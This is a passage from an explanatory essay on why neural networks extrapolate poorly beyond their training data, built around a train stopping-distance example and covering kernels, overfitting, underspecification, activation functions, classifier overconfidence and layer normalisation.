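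At a training input, the formula returns the target exactly. At any other input x, it returns the starting network's output f₀(x) plus a weighted sum of values of the kernel k. The coefficients in that sum depend on the training examples and the starting network. The input x affects the result only through f₀ and k, which come from the architecture and the random start, so the formula does not use the true answer at x.

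The effect of training far from the training examples therefore depends on the kernel. Some kernels that statisticians use widely in other methods approach zero as the inputs move apart. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) is 1 when the inputs coincide and about 0.0003 when they are 4 apart. The kernel of a ReLU network does not approach zero in this way. In the single-unit network, k(x, 2) equals 4x + 2 for positive x, so it grows without limit as x increases.

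The table applies the formula to one example, a speed of 2 with a stopping distance of 4, starting from the untrained output f₀(x) = x. It treats the single-unit kernel as fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, although this is not accurate for such a small network.

| Speed (m/s) | Untrained output (m) | After training, Gaussian kernel (m) | After training, ReLU kernel (m) | Truth (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
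| 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 36.4 | 400 |

With the Gaussian kernel, the example has practically no effect at 6 or 20, so the output there is whatever the untrained network gave. With the ReLU kernel, the example raises the output at 20 by 16.4 metres, over eight times as much as it raises the output at 2. That increase is not evidence about the stopping distance at 20 unless stopping distances vary in the way the kernel implies. If the brakes overheated at high speed and the true distance were 600 metres, every other number in the table would be the same.

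Wide ReLU networks behave similarly. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that without a normalising layer, their kernel grows without bound as an input moves away from the origin, at least relative to training inputs in roughly the same direction. The contributions of different training examples may cancel, but for some finite training sets they do not, and the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, then becomes arbitrarily large. Adding one layer norm, which rescales the signals passing through it to a standard size, keeps the kernel and therefore the output bounded, though the output may still be wrong.

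The formula also makes the inductive bias explicit. Xu and colleagues show that, setting the starting output f₀ aside, training selects the function with the smallest norm among those the kernel can build that fit the examples. The norm is a measure of size defined by the kernel, and its choice uses no knowledge of trains or any other subject. For a two-layer ReLU network, this preference for a small norm leads to straight lines far from the data.

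The formula assumes a fixed kernel, but training changes the kernel in networks of ordinary width. The examples can therefore also shape what the network treats as similar, which is the learned overlap that Marcus's critics had in mind. This gives the data a second way to affect outputs on distant inputs, and it sometimes helps, but the examples that shape the kernel still come from inside the support.

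### Is backpropagation to blame?

Backpropagation only computes derivatives, and it computes them correctly, so it is mostly not the reason training fails to find the right curve. The derivative for the spare weight v in the yard is zero because the loss does not depend on v. If the engineer replaced gradient descent with random search, or with a procedure that tried every possible weight, the loss would be just as flat in that direction.

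Marcus likewise finds no flaw in the training algorithm itself. He notes that Hebbian learning, an older rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together, has the same limitation in the copying task, because its updates also include the input's activity as a factor. The theorem on identity effects is more general still. It covers every learning method, gradient-based or not, that treats the two unseen letters alike.

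The training procedure partly determines which function the network ends up with. Ziomek and colleagues prove that when gradient descent trains a very wide network with a layer norm, the network's outputs, averaged over random starts, are bounded for every input. They also prove that this guarantee does not extend to every weight setting that minimises the loss, because some networks with layer norms have equally good settings with arbitrarily large outputs. A different procedure may therefore give a different answer at 20 metres per second, and perhaps a better one. But any reason to favour that answer would have to come from outside the yard's records.

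Marcus illustrates this with the pairs 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8. Most people would expect 7 → 7, but the rule "return even numbers unchanged and subtract 1 from odd ones" also fits the pairs perfectly and gives 7 → 6. A learner that never preferred one rule to another could give no answer, so Marcus holds that no learner is entirely free of bias. Methods other than neural networks also depend on such preferences. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar example, would return 9 metres for a train at 20 metres per second, which amounts to assuming that the distance stays the same beyond the last record. A quadratic fitted to three exact records would return 400 metres, which is right only because the brakes slow the train equally at every speed. If the brakes weakened at high speed, the quadratic would still fit the three records perfectly but give the wrong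 answer.

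## Why this failure is not overfitting

A network can make a scope error without overfitting, although people often blame overfitting when a network does well on its training data and badly in use. Overfitting is a failure on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, and the usual ways of detecting and curing it rely on data of that kind. A scope error typically occurs on data of a different kind.

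A network overfits when its average error is much larger on fresh examples from the training distribution than on the training examples themselves. This difference is called the generalisation gap. Suppose an engineer measures the stopping distance once at each of 61 speeds, with a random measuring error whose standard deviation is half a metre. A network that fits every measurement exactly has a training error of zero. If the engineer measures again at the same speeds, the network's answers still contain the old measuring errors and the new measurements contain fresh ones, so the average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 square metres. A network that returned exactly x², the true distance, would have an average squared error of 0.25 square metres on both sets.

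### One network, inside and outside its range

Twelve hidden units are enough to build the idealised network that returned 111 metres at a speed of 20. Its output is the sum of

max(0, x − t) + max(0, −x − t)

for t = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. Each straight piece of this function touches the curve x² at a multiple of 0.5 between −3 and 3, and the error at any speed is the square of the distance to the nearest touching point. At a speed of 1.2, for example, the nearest touching point is 1, so the error is 0.2², or 4 centimetres. Beyond 3, the nearest touching point is always 3, which gives the shortfall of (x − 3)² found earlier.

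Suppose the training records are exact, at speeds spaced 0.1 apart, and the engineer tests the network at the speeds halfway between them.

| Speeds (m/s) | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Training: −3.0, −2.9, … 3.0 | 2.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Held out, inside the range: −2.95, −2.85, … 2.95 | 2.3 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Outside: all speeds from 3 to 6 | 3 m | 9 m |
| Outside: all speeds from 3 to 20 | 96 m | 289 m |

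The held-out error is only slightly above the training error, so there is almost no overfitting. But the average error for inputs between 3 and 20 is more than 4,000 times the held-out error.

Training on unlimited further records from the yard would eliminate overfitting, because the chance patterns in one sample would average out, but the error at 20 would remain because none of the new records would be near 20. This test rules out overfitting as the explanation. It can't identify a scope error by itself, since a network too small for its task would also keep its error.

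### Bias and variance at a single speed

If the engineer repeated the whole procedure many times, with new records and new starting weights each time, the resulting networks would give somewhat different answers at a speed x. Let f̄(x) be their average answer, F(x) the true stopping distance and σ² the average squared measuring error. The expected squared error of one such network, judged against a new measurement at x, is

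σ² + (F(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

where E stands for the average over all the repetitions. The terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) credits this decomposition to work by Geman and colleagues in 1992. "Bias" here means an error, not inductive bias.

Noise comes from the measurements and does not depend on the network. Where there are many records, they constrain every repetition to nearly the same answer, so the variance is small, and the bias is also small if the network has enough hinges. At a speed of 20, no record constrains the output directly, so the variance depends on how much the last slope differs between repetitions, and the bias depends on how far the typical continuation is from the truth.

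Suppose three repetitions end with slopes of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 above a speed of 3. At a speed of 20, they predict 109.3, 111 and 112.7 metres. The variance of these predictions is about 1.9 square metres, while the squared bias is 289², or 83,521 square metres. More records from the yard might bring the slopes closer together, but the bias would hardly change.

The example shows that a scope error need not be just a large increase in variance, so it is not necessarily an extreme kind of overfitting. In real networks, bias and variance can rise together. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured both terms for image classifiers. Three times, they split the CIFAR-10 training images randomly into two halves and trained a network on each. When they tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise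 and blur, both terms rose, but most of the additional error was bias.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) further support the objection in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They prove that, for very wide networks, variance grows as the new inputs move away from the training inputs, and they conclude that variance dominates when the inputs change. The proof assumes that the training examples have almost no influence on one another. Their method averages the weights of separately trained networks, which reduces variance, and it improved results on DomainBed, a benchmark of shifted image data. It failed on a version of MNIST in which the link between colour and digit reverses at test time, because averaging does not reduce bias.

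But the same paper counts part of the error outside the support as bias. This "support mismatch" term is the squared difference between the truth and the average network, averaged over new inputs that the training distribution could not produce. So the objection is right about some inputs, such as images with noise in MNIST's dead pixels, where untrained random weights affect the answer, but it isn't right in general. Even where variance dominates, it isn't necessarily the variance that causes overfitting, because more data from the same source may not reduce it.

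### What the usual remedies do

Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation set stops falling. This limits how closely the network fits noise, but the validation set contains no speeds near 20, so it cannot be used to choose when to stop for those speeds. In the earlier example with one training record and a fixed ReLU kernel, full training gave 36.4 metres at a speed of 20. Stopping once the error on that record had halved would give 28.2 metres. This is further from the true 400 metres, but it would be closer if the true value were 25 metres.

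*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) tested methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, and found that early stopping made the estimates worse both in and out of distribution.

Weight penalties have a larger and less predictable effect on inputs outside the support of the training data. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), Transformers could either memorise their training examples or learn to reason. Their out-of-distribution accuracy was 15% without weight decay, no better than chance, and 91% with weight decay throughout training. Applying weight decay only in the first quarter of training had no effect, but applying it only in the second quarter raised accuracy to 93%.

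A penalty such as weight decay is part of a network's inductive bias, so it can correct failures far from the training data even when there is no overfitting to reduce. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes Transformers that generalised well in distribution but followed different rules outside it. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 learned a rule based on the first symbol of the input and were right about 55% of the time on out-of-distribution tests. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned a rule based on equal counts instead.

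A validation set can't be relied on to find the best weight-decay penalty for unfamiliar inputs. On the intensive-care data, *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* found that weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked best in distribution, but values between 10 and 100 worked best out of distribution. Tuning the penalty for in-distribution performance, as is usual, would have set it at least a thousand times too low for the unfamiliar patients.

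A smaller network would not help in the yard, even though it has less freedom to fit noise. Six hidden units can form a similar curve whose pieces touch x² at whole numbers, but the largest error inside the range rises from about 6 to 25 centimetres. With 24 units, that error falls to about 1.6 centimetres. In both cases, the output above 3 is still exactly 6x − 9. On the corrupted images, Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks had less bias and more variance. Since bias made up most of the error, shrinking the network may well be the wrong response to unfamiliar images.

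More data of the same kind is the most dependable cure for overfitting. Rocha and colleagues tested its effects by training ReLU networks with 12 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced points. Going from 5 to 150 points reduced the error almost eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable breakpoints, meaning places where the slope of the trained network changes by more than 0.05, changed little. The counts were 10, 10, 11 and 12, and 12 is the most that such a network can have.

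Two additional breakpoints cannot explain most of this improvement. The larger training sets mainly let the network place its breakpoints better. The added points provide no targets outside the training range. Lowering the training loss further does not guarantee that the network will extrapolate either, and it did not make the network extrapolate on a radial function in the same paper.

A different remedy also works on real regression problems. *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions* (Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik, 2024) compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on 15 real datasets, in more than 40,000 runs. The models included linear regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and two methods based on decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). The study also used two tools that search automatically for a good model, one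 of which, AutoKeras, builds neural networks.

They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula linking the inputs to the output, and gave the resulting formulas to the models as further inputs. On out-of-distribution samples, this improved the deep-learning models by 10.20% on average and the other models by 3.70%. Performance in distribution also improved, by slightly less. These modest gains came from the formulas, which add a preference for certain mathematical forms that neither a weight penalty nor more records of the same kind would supply.

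### Large networks that fit noise

Very large networks often fit every training example, including the noise, and still do well on held-out data. This contradicts the classical account, in which a network with far more parameters than examples should overfit badly because widening it reduces bias but increases variance.

Yang and colleagues explain this by measuring how bias and variance change with network width. Bias fell steadily as networks became wider, as the classical account predicts, but variance rose to a peak and then fell. Bias was usually the larger term, so total error simply fell. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, variance became large enough to produce "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They conjecture that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, brings the variance down in very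 wide networks.

The yard example shows how a network can fit noise with little harm. Suppose the 61 records again contain measuring errors, and the network follows the idealised curve except for a narrow spike at each record, just tall enough to reach it. Three more hidden units can make each spike, which is 0.002 wide and zero everywhere else. Together the spikes cover about 2% of the range, so a new speed chosen at random from the range will rarely land on one, and the held-out error is almost the same as without them. The training error is zero, so the network overfits by the gap definition, but this does little damage. At a speed of 20 the spikes contribute nothing, and the output is still 111 metres.

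Trained networks don't literally build such spikes. But in this picture, as in the theory of linear regression, a model can fit noise in ways that hardly affect its predictions for inputs typical of the training distribution. The same adjustments may matter a great deal for other inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training chooses the smallest output weights that fit the data exactly. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random weights have indistinguishable errors on the training distribution. But for either network, there is a small shift of the inputs that triples its error while barely affecting the other's. The researchers chose this shift to do damage,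 so it is a worst case, but it shows that a good held-out score for a very large network does not guarantee a low error after even a small shift.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They illustrate this with an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference.

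In the standard epidemic equations, a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day with an infectious period D of 10 days gives an early growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the equations predict a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second. The data contain no noise and the equations are exactly right, so overfitting can't explain the difference. Which forecast the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting values.

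The same thing happens with large neural networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that retraining standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers changes their true error rate on familiar inputs very little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03% between runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They tested the copies on altered versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual settings.

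| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. Every copy lost most of its accuracy on pixelated images, so choosing the best seed would not have prevented the failure. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but their shared failure needs another explanation, such as an inductive bias that suits none of the altered images.

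Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a starker contrast in speech recognition. They adapted the same model six times to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, again changing only the seed. On held-out audiobook speech, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best audiobook score had the highest error rate there.

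Some remedies for overfitting also failed here. On a separate collection of speech, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups varied from seed to seed. Increasing the clean audiobook training data from 100 to 460 hours made this variation 1.37 times as large. Training for three passes over the data instead of one made it 1.2 times as large, while the error on held-out audiobook speech stayed the same, so monitoring validation error would not have led to stopping sooner. Moving to 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the variation between seeds but did not remove it.

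Disagreement between retrained networks can therefore show that the data did not determine the answer, but the networks can also agree on a wrong answer. At a speed of 20, the three repetitions in the yard agreed to within four metres, and all were almost 300 metres short.

### Borderline cases

An input can lie between the training examples and still be unlike any of them. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, gives the example of a model of men's heights built from data on Bolivia and the Netherlands, which have some of the shortest and tallest men. Most other countries fall between the two, where the model has little data. On synthetic datasets, inputs in such gaps raised the error, though inputs beyond the range of the training data raised it more. These experiments used automatically selected models, so the effects may differ in size for neural networks.

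The yard example suggests why a gap between records is usually less dangerous than the region beyond them. If there are no records between speeds of 1 and 2, a straight line across the gap is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. At a speed of 4, which is as far beyond the last record as the gap is wide, the network is wrong by 1 metre. Records on both sides of a gap limit the error as long as stopping distances change smoothly between them. The distances would not change smoothly if the trains switched to a different brake at a speed of 1.5. An error in the gap is a scope error when there is no good support for assuming smoothness, and a randomly chosen test set will miss the error because the test set has the same gap.

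An engineer can look for such errors by holding out a whole group of cases instead of a random selection. Li, Rubungo and colleagues did this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), with more than 700 tasks that each left out one group of materials, such as those with a particular structural symmetry. They warn that rules of thumb about what counts as out-of-distribution lead to biased conclusions about how well models generalise. Materials in a held-out group may still resemble the training data, even if the group has a different name.

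Failures on rare subgroups are harder to classify as overfitting or scope error, because members of these subgroups do occur in the training distribution. Suppose that one train in a hundred carries heavy freight and needs 4 metres more than the others to stop from a speed of 2. A network that ignores freight adds only 4 centimetres to the average error at that speed, so the engineer has to compare training and held-out errors within the subgroup. If both are large, the network has failed to learn about freight. If only the held-out error is large, it has overfitted the few freight trains on record. In either case, relying on its answers for freight may also be a scope error, because a handful of examples gives little reason to trust them.

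Averages can also hide poor performance on much larger groups. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average performance there was high.

With a very small sample, overfitting and scope error are likely to occur together. The five-point network of Rocha and colleagues had a large error between its training points. More points from the same range would remove most of that error, as they would with overfitting, but would not correct the network's answer at 20. A small sample also makes the edge of the support hard to locate. If speeds in the yard are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the fastest of five randomly chosen trains will be moving at 2.5 on average, so an engineer with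 five records could easily mistake an ordinary speed for an unfamiliar one.

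## Outputs that continue in a straight line or level off

As inputs move far from the training data, the output of a network that predicts a number usually either continues in a straight line or settles at a constant. The activation function largely determines which of these happens, regardless of the true answer.

### The straight line beyond the last hinge

The twelve-unit network for the yard is small enough to check by hand. At any speed above 2.75, each of the six units of the form max(0, x − t) contributes x − t, and the six that face the other way contribute zero, so the output is

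(x − 0.25) + (x − 0.75) + (x − 1.25) + (x − 1.75) + (x − 2.25) + (x − 2.75) = 6x − 9

No unit switches on or off above a speed of 2.75, so the network's output keeps following this formula. At a speed of 200, the formula gives 1,191 metres, but the train would need 40,000.

The same reasoning applies to any ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Far enough to the right, every unit with a positive input weight w is on and every unit with negative w is off, so the slope is the sum of v × w over the units with positive w, where v is the unit's output weight. On the far left, the slope is the same sum over the units with negative w.

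The outputs of deeper networks also end in straight lines. Beyond the last hinge of the first layer, the input to each second-layer unit is a straight line. That line crosses zero at most once, so the unit switches on or off at most once more, and after that its output is either zero or a straight line. The same argument applies to each further layer.

When a network has many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, the hinges divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and the network is linear within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that any straight path from the origin eventually enters one of these regions and stays there. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't re-enter it, and the path can therefore change regions only a finite number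 of times.

This proves that the output eventually follows a straight line, but not where that line begins. For example, a second-layer unit that receives 50 − x is on at a speed of 20 and switches off at 50, so the output could still bend far outside the range of the yard's records.

### How soon the line begins

Xu and colleagues prove a more precise result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume squared loss and an extremely wide network whose neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Let v now be any direction from the origin. Starting at the point tv, take a further step of length h in the same direction. The slope of the output over that step is

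(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant β, which depends on the training data and on the direction. The difference from β shrinks as O(1/t), so going ten times as far out makes the upper bound on the difference about ten times smaller.

The rate comes from hinges that the random starting weights place outside the data. With a single input, a unit's hinge lies at −b/w. If w and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution, about 10% of the hinges lie above 3, 1.6% above 20 and 0.16% above 200. Training hardly moves them in this limit. Past an input of t, only the hinges above t can bend the output, and their share falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

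Xu and colleagues also tested networks of ordinary width, with two or four layers, on simple functions such as sums of squares, cosines and square roots. They used more than 2,000 combinations of task, data range and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 outputs along each, from the edge of the data to about ten times the training range. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction and computed R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. R² was above 0.99 in over 96% of cases, according to the appendix; the main text, less carefully, says every case.

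A straight line fitted to x² over such a stretch would have an R² of about 0.95, so an R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. It is still high enough to show that most of these networks' outputs did not follow a parabola.

The line may not continue the trend at the edge of the data. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, trained networks to predict how far a building sinks as the soil beneath it compresses. The true curve was 100 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres after t years, which rises quickly and then levels off just below 100. The networks trained on 20 readings from the first two years and fitted them to within about 3 millimetres. At year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 millimetres, but the true value was 99.3.

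The true curve reaches 63 millimetres at year two, when it is rising by 18 millimetres a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 210 millimetres at year ten. To reach 290, the network's output must have risen by an average of about 28 millimetres a year after year two. That is closer to the true curve's average over the first two years (32) than to its rate at year two. The difference may arise because a straight piece that covers a long stretch of the data reflects the average slope over that stretch.

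An input can be far from the training data but close to the origin. Engineers usually shift their inputs so that the data surround the origin, but Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers training inputs that all lie extremely far from the origin in one direction. For the same kind of very wide ReLU network, Kim derives an output that is quadratic near the origin instead of linear.

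Any smooth function is roughly quadratic over a short enough stretch, so Kim's result adds only that the curvature need not be zero, although it can be in some directions. Nonzero curvature is plausible near the origin because the random starting weights place hinges most densely there. The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns inputs far from the origin, so Kim's result does not contradict it. The curvature comes from the kernel and from distant examples, so the network may still be wrong about a quadratic target such as stopping distance.

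### Smooth activation functions

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh rises similarly from −1 to 1. Far to the right of the training data, a sigmoid unit with a positive input weight approaches 1, and one with a negative input weight approaches 0. The output of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units therefore levels off at its final bias c plus the sum of the output weights of the units with positive input weights. Far to the left, it levels off at c plus the sum of the output weights of the units with negative input weights. Training does not directly constrain either total, because the data lie in between.

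Rocha and colleagues trained three networks, each with 64 hidden units and a different activation function, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Outside it, the sigmoid network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is only 9 at both edges of the data.

A network's output can more than double beyond the training data because some units flatten slowly. A sigmoid unit with an input weight of 0.1 and no bias outputs 0.57 at x = 3, 0.88 at x = 20 and 0.99 at x = 50. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches its constants exponentially fast, whatever its depth. But the speed depends on the weights, so the output may start to level off at the edge of the data or well beyond it.

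In Kumar's experiment, the tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early. They predicted that the building would have sunk 60 to 61 millimetres by year ten, slightly less than it had already sunk by year two. Their predictions were still much more accurate than the ReLU network's, because the true curve also levels off.

Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to improve predictions outside the training range by adding together several sigmoid networks of different depths. Just outside that range, the average squared error on a sine wave fell from 1.172 to 0.082. On a tanh curve, where the ordinary network was already accurate, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. A sum of functions that each approach a constant also approaches a constant, so the combined network must still level off eventually, and the improvement on the sine wave can last only for a limited distance.

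Networks that use GELU, an activation function common in Transformers, are harder to predict. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is almost z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative, so a GELU unit resembles a ReLU unit with a rounded corner. A single unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, so a whole network might do the same.

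The network that Rocha and colleagues trained grew on both sides. Of its 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The first group grows to the right and the second to the left, so each side of the graph has its own set of growing units. Two units with opposite input weights are enough to show the effect. Their sum is

xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(Φ(x) − Φ(−x))

When x is large and positive, the bracket is close to 1 and the sum is close to x. When x is large and negative, the bracket is close to −1 and the sum is close to −x, which is also positive. The sum therefore grows in both directions, although each unit grows in only one.

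Far from the data, the trained network's slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the slopes of 6 and −6 that x² has at the edges of the training range. At x = 200, the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, it followed x² more closely than the other two networks did, so an engineer who tested it only slightly outside the data might conclude that it had learned the curve.

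The output usually grows on both sides for this task. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of various widths, and the outputs of 14 grew on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights after training, so its output levelled off on the left.

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that, as the input grows, the output of a feedforward network of any fixed size approaches a straight line if the network uses ReLU and a constant if it uses tanh. The proof depends only on how the activation function behaves for very large positive and negative inputs, so it extends to similar activation functions such as leaky ReLU and Swish. None of these networks can therefore continue a repeating wave indefinitely.

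The shape of a network's output outside the training range depends on its activation function. Xu and colleagues tried units that square their input. Two-layer networks of these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not. Squaring a square produces higher powers of x, so the four-layer networks' output grows faster than the true function.

### Classifiers that become more certain

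A classifier normally computes one score for each class and turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The usual method is the softmax function, which gives class k the confidence

e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring class a confidence of 62%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%.

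In a ReLU network, each class's score eventually follows a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, so the gap between two scores with different slopes grows without limit. If the gap grows in proportion to the distance, multiplying an input by 14 raises a confidence of 62% to 99.9%. For a distant input, the network predicts the class whose score rises fastest in that direction, regardless of whether the input resembles any member of that class.

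Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost every input to a ReLU network with any number of classes, multiplying the input by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class as close to 1 as one likes. The theorem requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any linear region, which is very likely to hold in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only increases the multiplier needed.

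They also measured how large α has to be in practice by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by an increasing α until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The table gives the median α for classifiers trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The networks in the last column were also trained on noise images, with a penalty for high confidence on those images or slightly altered versions of them.

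| Training images | Median α, ordinary training | Median α, with the noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The penalty raised the necessary α in three of the four cases, and by a very large amount for MNIST, but it did not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can prevent this.

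Most of these enlarged inputs are not images, because their pixel values lie outside the permitted range. The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs with a fixed maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also tested the enlarged inputs after moving them back into the permitted range. With ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

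However, networks are not generally more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on noise that had not been scaled up. The last two figures are far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes, but they are not close to 100%. The theorem describes confidence far along a ray leading away from the training data, and many real unfamiliar inputs are not that far out.

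Some other architectures avoid overconfidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples. Far from those examples, the bumps fade and the scores approach zero, so with ten classes each confidence approaches 10%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to an ordinary ReLU classifier and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

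### Layer normalisation

A layer norm takes the values in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides the results by their standard deviation. Suppose a layer contains the values x + 2, 2x and 3x + 1.

| Input x | Values before | Values after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 4, 7 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |
| 20 | 22, 40, 61 | −1.19, −0.06, 1.25 |
| 200 | 202, 400, 601 | −1.22, −0.01, 1.23 |

As x goes from 20 to 200, the values entering the layer norm grow about tenfold, but the values leaving it hardly change. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers, so the output levels off even if every unit is a ReLU.

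Outputs that level off are useful in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Many such systems use a network to estimate the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates keep rising in a straight line, the most extreme actions may look best because they are furthest from the data. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces runaway estimates to this behaviour. In a ReLU network, training on one action can change the estimates for distant actions more than the estimate for that action, and the system then uses those inflated estimates as targets for further training. Adding a layer norm kept the estimates stable.

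Layer norm can limit the size of a network's output. After a layer norm without extra scaling, the squares of a layer's m values add up to m. If these values pass through a ReLU and then directly to the output, the output (apart from its bias) can't exceed √m times the length of the vector of output weights. With 128 units, √m is about 11.3. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) and *WOMBET* (2026) both rely on a bound of this kind. It limits how large the output can get once training is over, but not how large the output weights can become during training.

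The theorem by Ziomek and colleagues deals with that problem for extremely wide networks. Its bound on the average output takes training into account and is finite for any finite training set, wherever the layer norm is placed. The bound grows with the number of training examples, so it may be far above any output that actually occurs.

Their experiments with ordinary networks agree with the theorem. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without a layer norm, the output continued the trend it had near the edge of the data. With a layer norm, the output soon levelled off, and the position of the layer norm made little difference.

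They also tested whether levelling off improves predictions, using a collection of 45,730 protein structures. The networks predicted a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical properties. The networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and were tested on larger ones. R², which measures how well the predictions account for the true values, was about 0.6 on small proteins with or without a layer norm. On large ones it was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without, mainly because the network without one made more extreme predictions.

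This is good evidence that a bounded output can be safer, but not that it is correct. On the straight-line task, the plain network's output correctly continued the line, while the networks with a layer norm gave wrong answers because their outputs levelled off. In the yard, the train needs 400 metres at a speed of 20, so an output that levelled off near the last recorded distance of 9 metres would be even worse than 111 metres.

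### What the distant output depends on

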